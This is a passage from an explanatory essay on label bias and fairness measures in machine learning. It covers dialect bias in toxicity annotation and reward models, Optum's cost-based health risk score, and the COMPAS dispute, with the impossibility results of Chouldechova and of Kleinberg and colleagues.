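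The researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of the changes. But they warn strongly against using the method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English and could introduce toxic language of its own. The method also treats a tweet as harmless only if it still looks harmless in white people's English. Zhou and colleagues recommend that speakers of the dialect or experts on it label the tweets.

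### When a post has no single right label

Relabelling assumes that every post has a correct label, and a serious objection is that some posts don't. A reclaimed slur can be affectionate between friends and threatening from a stranger, so the words alone don't determine whether it is offensive. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that subjective tasks often have no single right answer and that a majority vote hides useful disagreement. They cite a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled tweets differently from graduate students.

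The objection holds for slurs, but it doesn't justify every label. Someone who thinks "I saw his ass yesterday" is an insult has misunderstood the sentence.

For ambiguous posts, a dataset can record whose judgment each label reflects. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's labels, along with their social background where this doesn't endanger their privacy, and explaining how the developers recruited them. "Offensive" then becomes a more modest and useful claim, such as that two people who don't know the dialect found the tweet offensive and one who does found it friendly.

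Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a model that learns from these separate judgments. It uses one shared analysis of the text to predict each annotator's label separately. When the predicted labels differ, the software can send the post to a human moderator. The researchers also tested how well the majority of the predicted labels matched the original majority label, and the model did as well as or better than ordinary models on seven tasks. But a platform that used only the majority prediction would again discard the minority's judgments.

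*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) instead predicts what members of the group targeted by a post would think of it, and its predictions were 22% better than those of a model that ignored individual annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with one another, which could reveal a minority view even if nobody has recorded the annotators' backgrounds.

None of these methods determines whether a platform should remove the post or leave it up, so the platform has to decide whose judgment counts. It can reasonably give more weight to the people a post attacks, and ask speakers of the dialect what an unfamiliar phrase means. If those two groups disagree, the platform faces a moral choice that it can't avoid by collecting more votes.

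### Preference data and reward models

Chatbot developers now use human judgments in a similar way. Annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers as people would, and the developer uses its scores to train the chatbot. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejected Dialects* that outsiders know little about who annotates most of these preference datasets.

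Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They translated the texts into African American English using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, and assumed that people's preferences would stay the same. Every model chose the preferred answer less often after translation. Accuracy dropped by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly chose a refusal to guess a partner's iPhone PIN when the request was in standard English, but chose an answer that gave a PIN when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

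All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. This is weaker evidence of prejudice, because the translations were only moderately natural and the models might have been penalising clumsy text. Results were mixed for pairs of texts written by people, with slightly more models giving the higher score to the dialect version than to the standard one. But those texts were mostly tweets without a request, unlike what reward models normally score.

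The models also favored replies in standard English when the request was in African American English. This may not be a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The choice of dialect for a chatbot's replies is one of several cases where treating groups alike may be a mistake.

Later work suggests that the penalty for African American English is not uniform. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in both standard English and African American English, with the same correct answer in each version. Eight models showed a significant preference, but its direction changed with the type of problem. On average, the models favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for logic and planning, and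 all the effects were small. For one family of models, further training reversed the preference without removing it.

Such reversals can make a biased model look neutral. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that some leading reward models gave higher scores to text that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but also to text that confirmed stereotypes about gender and profession. The two tendencies cancelled out, so the models' average bias was close to zero.

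*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports that asking a reward model to take a particular group's point of view is not enough to correct it. Better preference labels would not fully solve the problem either. *The Dialect Tax* reports that language models, including GPT-5.5, still reason less well about problems in African American English. Models also predict the dialect less well before any annotator has compared their answers, which suggests that part of the disadvantage comes from the text they are first trained on.

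### Language models as annotators

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to label texts because it is much cheaper than paying people. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, from nine organisations. He wrote 35 short texts in two versions with the same content, one in standard English and one in African American English. All 19 models were more likely to call the African American English version angry, and 18 were more likely to call it toxic. On average, the share of "toxic" answers was 9 percentage points higher for the African American English versions.

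The models were also about 30 points less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in the dialect. When Törnberg gave them descriptions of people and changed only the names, they slightly favoured Black names, as recent models do in tests with CVs. He suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can easily see, since a different name is more noticeable than a different way of speaking. An employer who tested a model only with names could therefore conclude that it favours Black applicants, even though it would rate many of them lower when they wrote in their own dialect.

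Telling human annotators the dialect made them more lenient, but telling a language model can make it more biased. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that naming the dialect strengthened the bias in every model tested. Directly comparing tweets in the two dialects also strengthened it.

Researchers usually validate a model's labels by comparing a small sample with labels from people. Törnberg thinks this is unlikely to reveal the bias, and if the people share it, it will appear as agreement. A vote among several models would not help much either, because nearly all of them are biased in the same direction. Pairs of texts with the same meaning in both dialects are a better test, if people who speak the dialect have checked them.

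## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Recording what someone paid for a patient's care doesn't require the interpretation that can lead people to mislabel tweets. Even when medical bills are accurate, a model trained on them can disadvantage a group if hospitals use its cost predictions to decide who is most ill. This happened with a risk score sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group.

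### Choosing patients for extra care

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and better coordinated treatment. The programs are expensive, so places are limited. Health systems would ideally choose the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to predict, they usually assume these are the patients with the greatest needs, and use software to find them. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year.

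Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had data that outside researchers rarely get: the score's inputs, its predictions, the outcome it was trained to predict and the patients' later health records. Their sample came from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All had insurance. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

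Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26.3% more active chronic illnesses, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. They also had higher blood pressure at equal scores, and laboratory tests showed more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier research to calculate that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

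They then simulated a score without this gap. They replaced a healthier white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better score would probably produce a smaller increase, because it would have to predict the year's illnesses, while the simulation used illnesses already recorded.

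### How equal illness led to unequal cost

The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. The claims data included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The software did not use race as an input. Hospitals treated the predicted cost as a measure of need.

Cost was a convenient proxy. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that it summarises people's health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. The choice was also defensible, because the programs are partly meant to save money and sicker people cost more on average. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how accurately they predicted cost.

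But an illness produces a bill only if the patient gets care. First the patient has to reach a clinic, which may require transport, childcare and time off work. A doctor then has to take the symptoms seriously and offer treatment, and the patient has to trust the doctor enough to accept it. Poverty can interfere with the first step even for insured patients, and discrimination or mistrust can interfere with the others. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor.

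Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. The gap was still $1,144 after adjusting for which illnesses they had. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Simple averages would have hidden the problem. Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2. They supplied 12% of the annual records but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so about 4.5% of Black patients' records qualified for the program, compared with 2.8% of white patients'. An auditor who checked only for statistical parity might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

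*Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that the usual methods for explaining a model's predictions would probably have shown that cost was important. But an auditor would still have needed to know about unequal access to care to see why that mattered.

### Why the calibration test passed

Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, presents the case to economics students as a puzzle. The score did not use race, patients with identical medical histories got identical scores, and the score was calibrated. The answer depends on what it was calibrated to predict. Here calibration means an equal average outcome *Y* at each risk score *R*:

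E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

Black and white patients with the same score had almost equal costs on average. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the average number of chronic illnesses differed between Black and white patients with the same score, so the score fails the test when *Y* is illness instead of cost.

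In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 patients each. In group 1, each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending a year. Group 2 has worse access to care, so each illness leads to only $1,500. A model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, and the hospital offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000.

| Chronic illnesses | Patients in group 1 | Cost per patient in group 1 | Patients in group 2 | Cost per patient in group 2 |
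|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $2,000 | 10 | $1,500 |
| 2 | 30 | $4,000 | 20 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 20 | $6,000 | 40 | $4,500 |
| 4 | 10 | $8,000 | 30 | $6,000 |

The hospital selects 30 people from each group, so statistical parity holds. Everyone's cost equals their score, so calibration holds too. Equalized odds also holds when the outcome is a cost of at least $6,000, because the model makes no mistakes about cost in either group.

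Now suppose anyone with three or more illnesses needs the program. All 30 such people in group 1 get a place, but only 30 of the 70 in group 2 do. The false negative rate is 0% in group 1 and 57% in group 2. Forty people in group 2 don't get a place, although they are exactly as ill as 20 people in group 1 who do.

If the hospital instead gave its 60 places to the sickest patients, it would first admit the 40 people with four illnesses. It could then hold a lottery for the other 20 places among the 60 people with three illnesses. On average, about 17 people from group 1 and 43 from group 2 would get a place. This allocation matches need better, but it violates statistical parity.

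Calibration and equalized odds compare a model's predictions with a recorded outcome, so any errors in that record also affect these measures. If the records understate one group's needs, a model that reproduces the understatement counts as accurate. The same problem arises when annotators mislabel a dialect as offensive, or when arrests stand in for crimes. Better cost predictions cannot fix the health-care algorithm because, as Obermeyer and colleagues explain, if equally ill groups have different costs, an accurate prediction of cost must be biased as a measure of health.

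Developers still test cost predictions in this way. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes a model for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. The researchers checked its cost predictions for racial bias by comparing them with observed costs in each racial group. This comparison is a sensible check on a cost forecast, but it would not reveal that a group's spending was too low for its needs.

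Comparing groups can still reveal bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in this algorithm with a calibration test that used direct measures of health instead of cost. They could run this test only because the hospital had linked its insurance claims to medical records.

### Changing what the model predicts

To find out how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. They gave all three the same kind of inputs, without race, and changed only the outcome. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and another predicted the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

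| The model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, while the selected patients' share of avoidable costs fell only from 18.7% to 18.2%. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent expensive emergencies would therefore lose very little by selecting people for illness, though it would do better with the model trained on avoidable cost.

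Whether the change makes a score less accurate depends on the label used to measure accuracy. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) used the hospital's data to test whether an alternative algorithm could be both fairer and more accurate than the original. It found evidence that this was possible when accuracy was measured against illness, but the improvement was not statistically significant when accuracy was measured against cost.

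Optum repeated the original analysis and found the same results, according to a *Nature* report in the AI Incident Database, but called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". It said that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information used to select patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. This is a reasonable point about the 97th percentile figures, because the score alone did not determine who enrolled. But doctors did little to correct the score's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, which is not statistically different from the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores. Choosing the people with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

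New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the researchers had found the model highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do", as Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reports. The model did predict cost well, but its score was a poor guide to who needed care because it was designed to predict cost.

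The developer worked with the researchers to correct the algorithm. In the developer's national data on 3.7 million insured patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The team kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers, who were not paid for this work, planned to develop a broader measure of health for a later version.

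### What recorded diagnoses miss

After the repair, 16% of the measured gap remained, perhaps partly because the new index still included cost. The researchers measured the gap using recorded illnesses, but a diagnosis enters the records only after a patient has seen a doctor. Recorded diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgment and limited resources as well as disease, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*.

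This could have affected the hospital's figures. Black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients but fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94, so doctors may have had fewer chances to diagnose them. If doctors missed more illnesses in Black patients, the true difference at the 97th percentile was greater than 26%. Laboratory tests depend less on a doctor's judgment, but somebody has to order them. Even a measuring device can be biased. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups than for others.

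In the invented example, suppose doctors have overlooked one illness each in 10 of the 30 sickest people in group 2. A model that perfectly predicts recorded illnesses will predict three illnesses instead of four for those ten. A calibration test that uses the same records will show no bias, just as the test on cost showed none. The new label is much better than the old one, but it still partly measures access to care.

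### When only the proxy is available

A hospital that has only cost data may improve its predictions by using less information. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict future cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. The larger model used 150 facts about each patient, including past costs, age, sex and race. The smaller one left out past costs and demographics and used only 128 facts about current health.

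For every program size, the smaller model was better at finding people who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it selected more Black patients. This is because past spending improves predictions of cost but worsens predictions of illness. If two patients have the same current illnesses, the one who spent more on care last year will probably spend more next year too, perhaps because they live near a good clinic, but that patient isn't necessarily sicker.

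Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a condition for when this happens. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the proxy, *Z* the feature in question and *X* all the other features. Suppose the model's prediction changes linearly with *Z*. Then leaving *Z* out reduces the mean squared error in predicting *Y* if either of these holds:

- E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)] = 0
- E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)] and E[Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*)] have opposite signs.

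In words, among people who are alike in every other recorded way, *Z* is unrelated to illness on average, or goes with higher cost but less illness, or goes with lower cost but more illness. A developer can check the relationship with cost in the data, but usually has to assume the relationship with illness, because the data don't record illness. Removing features at random could just as easily make the model worse.

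A developer can also model how the proxy was produced. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) propose treating the true outcome as unknown and modeling statistically how it produces the recorded one. In the invented example, an analyst who knew that group 2 spends 25% less per illness could work out that $4,500 in that group indicates the same level of illness as $6,000 in group 1. An analyst who did not know the figure could try a range of values and see how much the ranking of patients changes. If it changes a lot, the data are not good enough to decide who is sickest, and the hospital needs better measurements.

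Collecting those measurements for a small sample may be enough to expose a bad label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* revisited the choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness. Its method could identify the least biased of the three using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. A hospital could run such a comparison before building a full model, although it can only choose among the labels it has collected.

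### Cost-based scores in use today

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that Medicaid programs still typically choose patients for care management with scores that predict either future cost or future use of emergency departments and hospitals. Like cost, hospital use is an imperfect proxy for need because it depends on whether people seek care.

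Cost predictions also determine how much the US government pays private Medicare Advantage plans, which insure older and disabled people. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) explain in *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* that a plan receives a sum fixed in advance, adjusted for differences in expected cost. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* describes a model that predicts these costs much better than the official one. It places 15.8% of Black beneficiaries and 22.9% of Hispanic beneficiaries in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under the official model. The new model's shares closely match those based on actual spending. If low spending partly reflects poor access to care, basing payments on the more accurate predictions would give plans less money to care for people who already receive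 too little care. Reitsma and colleagues argue that changes to the algorithm need to be combined with other policies, because they cannot remove health disparities on their own.

Sheth and colleagues tested a different target: how much each patient was expected to benefit from the program. The patients with the greatest need may not benefit the most. A patient on a ventilator may be extremely ill but unable to use a care coordinator, while someone who has just started insulin may avoid a crisis with a little help. The study followed 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State. Some clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while others began ranking them by how much the program was likely to reduce that risk. Only about a fifth of the top-priority patients were the same under both methods.

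Ranking by benefit led to 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month, about half the expected number. The estimated reduction was 65 for Black patients and 106 for white patients, but both figures are uncertain and the difference could be due to chance. The result is promising but needs confirmation, because the clinics were not assigned at random and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that ran the program and could profit from the algorithm. The study also defined benefit as fewer hospital visits, so the ranking could overlook seriously ill people who avoid hospitals and therefore have few visits to prevent.

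California has gone further in changing the label. Its *Welfare and Institutions Code* requires the algorithms that assess patients in its Medicaid program, Medi-Cal, to reduce racial and other biases by considering how ill people are relative to how much care they use. The state's health department, DHCS, has built a standard score that health plans must use from 1 January 2027, according to its *About RSST*. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes separate models for adverse events, social problems and underuse of care. The underuse models are meant to identify people who are unlikely to get recommended treatment despite known health risks. A score based on cost would tend to rank these people low because they use so little care.

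DHCS compared the results by race, ethnicity, language, age and sex, and its chosen thresholds met its equity standard for all but one subgroup of adults and one of children. For children, the score worked slightly less well for boys, because some of the preventive care it counted was only for girls. DHCS attributes this to the definition of the outcome rather than to model bias. That is plausible, but the gap still deserves correction, because Optum's score was also biased by how its developer had defined the outcome. Whatever the threshold, the underuse models are designed to detect missed care among people with known health risks, so someone with undiagnosed diabetes may still appear healthy.

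## COMPAS: two fairness tests that cannot both be passed

Optum's health score passed a calibration test because the test used the wrong outcome. In the dispute over COMPAS, an American score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the critics and the developer used the same data and the same outcome but chose different measures of fairness.

Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Officials in many states consult the score when they decide on bail, sentencing or parole. It is based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, and it does not use race. According to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, the company keeps its exact calculations secret, so defendants cannot find out what produced their scores.

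### ProPublica's analysis

The investigation compared two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black, got a high risk score, and Vernon Prater, who is white, got a low one. ProPublica found that two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

To find out whether such mistakes followed a pattern, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they kept only people scored before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release. They then matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing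 a hearing.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated everyone with a score of 5 or more, which the company labels "medium" or "high", as higher risk. A false positive is therefore a person with a higher-risk label and no new arrest. These are the results for the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in the main comparison:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
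| Higher risk, new arrest (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among people who did have a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. Longer criminal records explain only part of these differences. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data, adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were still 1.72 times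 as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Its defence relies on the last row of the table. Among people with a higher-risk label, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova calls this predictive parity and confirmed that COMPAS had it at the usual cut-offs. She also found that the scores were approximately calibrated by race.

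ProPublica's dataset contained a mistake that made the COMPAS label look more reliable than it was. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data included too many people with new arrests, because the reporters had not applied the two-year cut-off to them properly. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rate hardly changes, because it concerns only people without a new arrest. The false negative rate hardly changes either, because the surplus people had low and higher scores in roughly the same proportions as the others with new arrests. But the positive predictive value falls from 61% to about 52% if both error rates stay at ProPublica's overall figures.

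### Why the two tests conflict

Chouldechova showed that the company's finding and ProPublica's are connected. For any group of defendants, let *p* be the base rate, here the share who will be arrested again. PPV, FPR and FNR stand for the positive predictive value, the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

Correctly flagged people make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and wrongly flagged people make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong to correct flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore:

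(1 − *p*) × FPR / [*p* × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are identical. Any difference in base rates must then appear in the false positive rate. Take two invented groups of 1,000 defendants, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both:

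| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will have a new arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Will have no new arrest | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 26.7% |

Group 1 has more wrongly flagged people and fewer people without a new arrest, so its false positive rate, which is the first number divided by the second, is higher. This gap can appear even if nobody treats the groups differently.

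The formula also shows where the gap in Broward County came from. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. That ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the lower false negative rate for Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher PPV.

Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule that gives everyone with a higher-risk label a longer sentence. Among people who will not reoffend, the groups' average sentences would differ by the added time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added a year in jail, Black defendants in Broward County who had no new arrest would have served about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who had none.

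A court could remove the gap only by making something else unequal. In the invented example, it could keep the PPV at 60% and cut group 1's false positive rate to 26.7%, but it would then miss 60% of that group's future arrests instead of 40%. Chouldechova calculates that the same approach in Broward County would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%.

Alternatively, the court could give both groups the same error rates and let the PPV differ. With a false positive rate of 26.7% and a false negative rate of 40% in both invented groups, the label would be right for 69% of flagged people in group 1 and 60% in group 2. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best choice. A court could move towards it by using a different cut-off for each group, but it could then treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their race. Many people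 would call that discrimination, and American courts might well forbid it.

### Probabilities, approval rates and the same problem

Chouldechova's formula applies to a yes-or-no label. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for probability scores. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration in the strict sense, which means that scores match the actual rates in each group. The other two are that the average score is the same in both groups among people who will have the outcome, and also among people who will not.

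The core of the proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who will have a new arrest, and *y* the average score of those who will not. If the scores meet the last two conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. The average score in a group with base rate *p* is then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, and calibration requires this average to equal *p*:

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which means *y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*)

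The same *x* and *y* must satisfy this equation for both groups. If the groups have different base rates, that is possible only when 1 − *x* + *y* is zero, which makes *y* = 0 and *x* = 1. The score must then be 1 for everyone who will be arrested again and 0 for everyone else.

The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Equal base rates make this possible but do not guarantee it. Giving everybody the same score would then meet all three, but it would not help a judge distinguish between individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result does not depend on software, so a court that replaced COMPAS with human estimates of risk would face the same conflict.

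A more recent proof concerns statistical parity, which the COMPAS dispute had left aside. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, consider a lender that selects applicants who are likely to repay. If equalized odds holds, the difference between two groups' selection rates is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × [(1 − FNR) − FPR]

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or 1 − FNR equals FPR. In the second case, people who would repay are no more likely to be selected than people who would not, so the lender's selection is no better than a lottery. That is why the bank's lottery satisfied both measures exactly, although its two groups had different base rates.

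If base rates differ, any model that selects equal shares of each group and does better than random selection must have unequal error rates, as the bank's model did when it approved 30% of each group. An auditor who compares only selection rates would miss the difference in error rates.

This matters because selection rates are often all an auditor has. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing selection rates when it assesses risk profiling, but does not explicitly mention error rates. They advise investigators to check whether base rates differ before relying on statistical parity. This is good advice, but an investigator without outcome data may only be able to guess the base rates.

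### What the arrest records leave out

The proofs apply to whatever outcome the analyst has recorded. In Broward County the outcome was a new arrest, but the courts wanted to predict new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people without a new arrest may therefore have reoffended.

If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates can differ even if behaviour does not. Suppose 60% of both groups reoffend, and the police rearrest 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County. The 60%, 85% and 65% are only illustrative, and the groups' true reoffending rates may well have differed. But we cannot tell from arrest records alone, just as drug arrests in Oakland were a poor guide to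 drug use.

Arrest records also contain a selective labels problem. A defendant who is in jail has little chance to commit a crime outside it, so nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Take group 1 from the invented example again, and suppose judges detain half of the 500 flagged people at random. The analyst's results depend on what happens to the detained people in the data:

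| Treatment of detained people | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst knows what they would have done | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Analyst leaves them out | 25% | 57% | 60% |
| Analyst counts them as having no new arrest | 54% | 57% | 30% |

The score and the defendants are the same in every row. If judges detain a larger share of one racial group, an analyst could find a gap that does not exist or miss one that does. In one of its analyses, ProPublica excluded the time people spent in custody. This avoids counting a month in jail as a month without crime, but it does not show what a detained person would have done if released.

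Judges do not detain people at random, which makes the problem harder. They may notice something the records omit, such as a threat the defendant made in court. The high-scoring defendants they release may then be safer than those they jail with the same score.

### Which measure matters

Better records would not settle which measure a court should use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that both sides can appeal to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. For ProPublica, two defendants are alike if neither will reoffend, so they should have the same chance of a low score. For the company, they are alike if they have the same score, so they should be equally likely to reoffend. The company's version is easier for a judge to act on, because the judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Defendants who would not reoffend have more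 reason to care about ProPublica's version.

The philosopher Brian Hedden sides with calibration. He argues that it is the only one of the proposed statistical criteria that fairness could require, and he defends this with an example about coins. Each person gets a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and everybody goes into one of two rooms. An algorithm knows each coin's exact chance and predicts heads whenever it is above 50%. Suppose the rooms contain these people:

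| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People and their chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Expected heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| PPV | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

Hedden thinks the algorithm is obviously fair because it uses the best possible information about each person and ignores which room they are in. Its scores are calibrated, since people with a 75% coin get heads 75% of the time. But the rooms differ on every measure in the table except the base rate. If the algorithm is perfectly fair despite its unequal error rates, then fairness does not require equal error rates.

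In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt this measure is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. If the police in Broward County had arrested another 1,600 Black residents for trivial reasons, and all of them had scored low and not been arrested again, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have dropped from 45% to about 24%, almost closing the gap with white defendants. But the 805 wrongly flagged people would have been no better off, and 1,600 others would have been arrested needlessly.

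This is a strong objection to using equal error rates as a target, but it does not show that a calibrated score is fair. In the abstract of the talk *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the researcher Sharad Goel warns that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable". The bank with poor records on one group had calibrated scores and still refused everyone in that group.

Others think Hedden's rooms are too unlike real social groups to support his conclusion. Hertweck, Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi object that Hedden's algorithm uses each person's own chance of heads, whereas a score like COMPAS is based on what similar people did in the past (summarised in Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). They consider this difference morally important, so a fairness measure that does not matter for coins may matter for defendants. Also, unlike a room number,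 race has affected where people live, how they earn a living and how often the police stop them.

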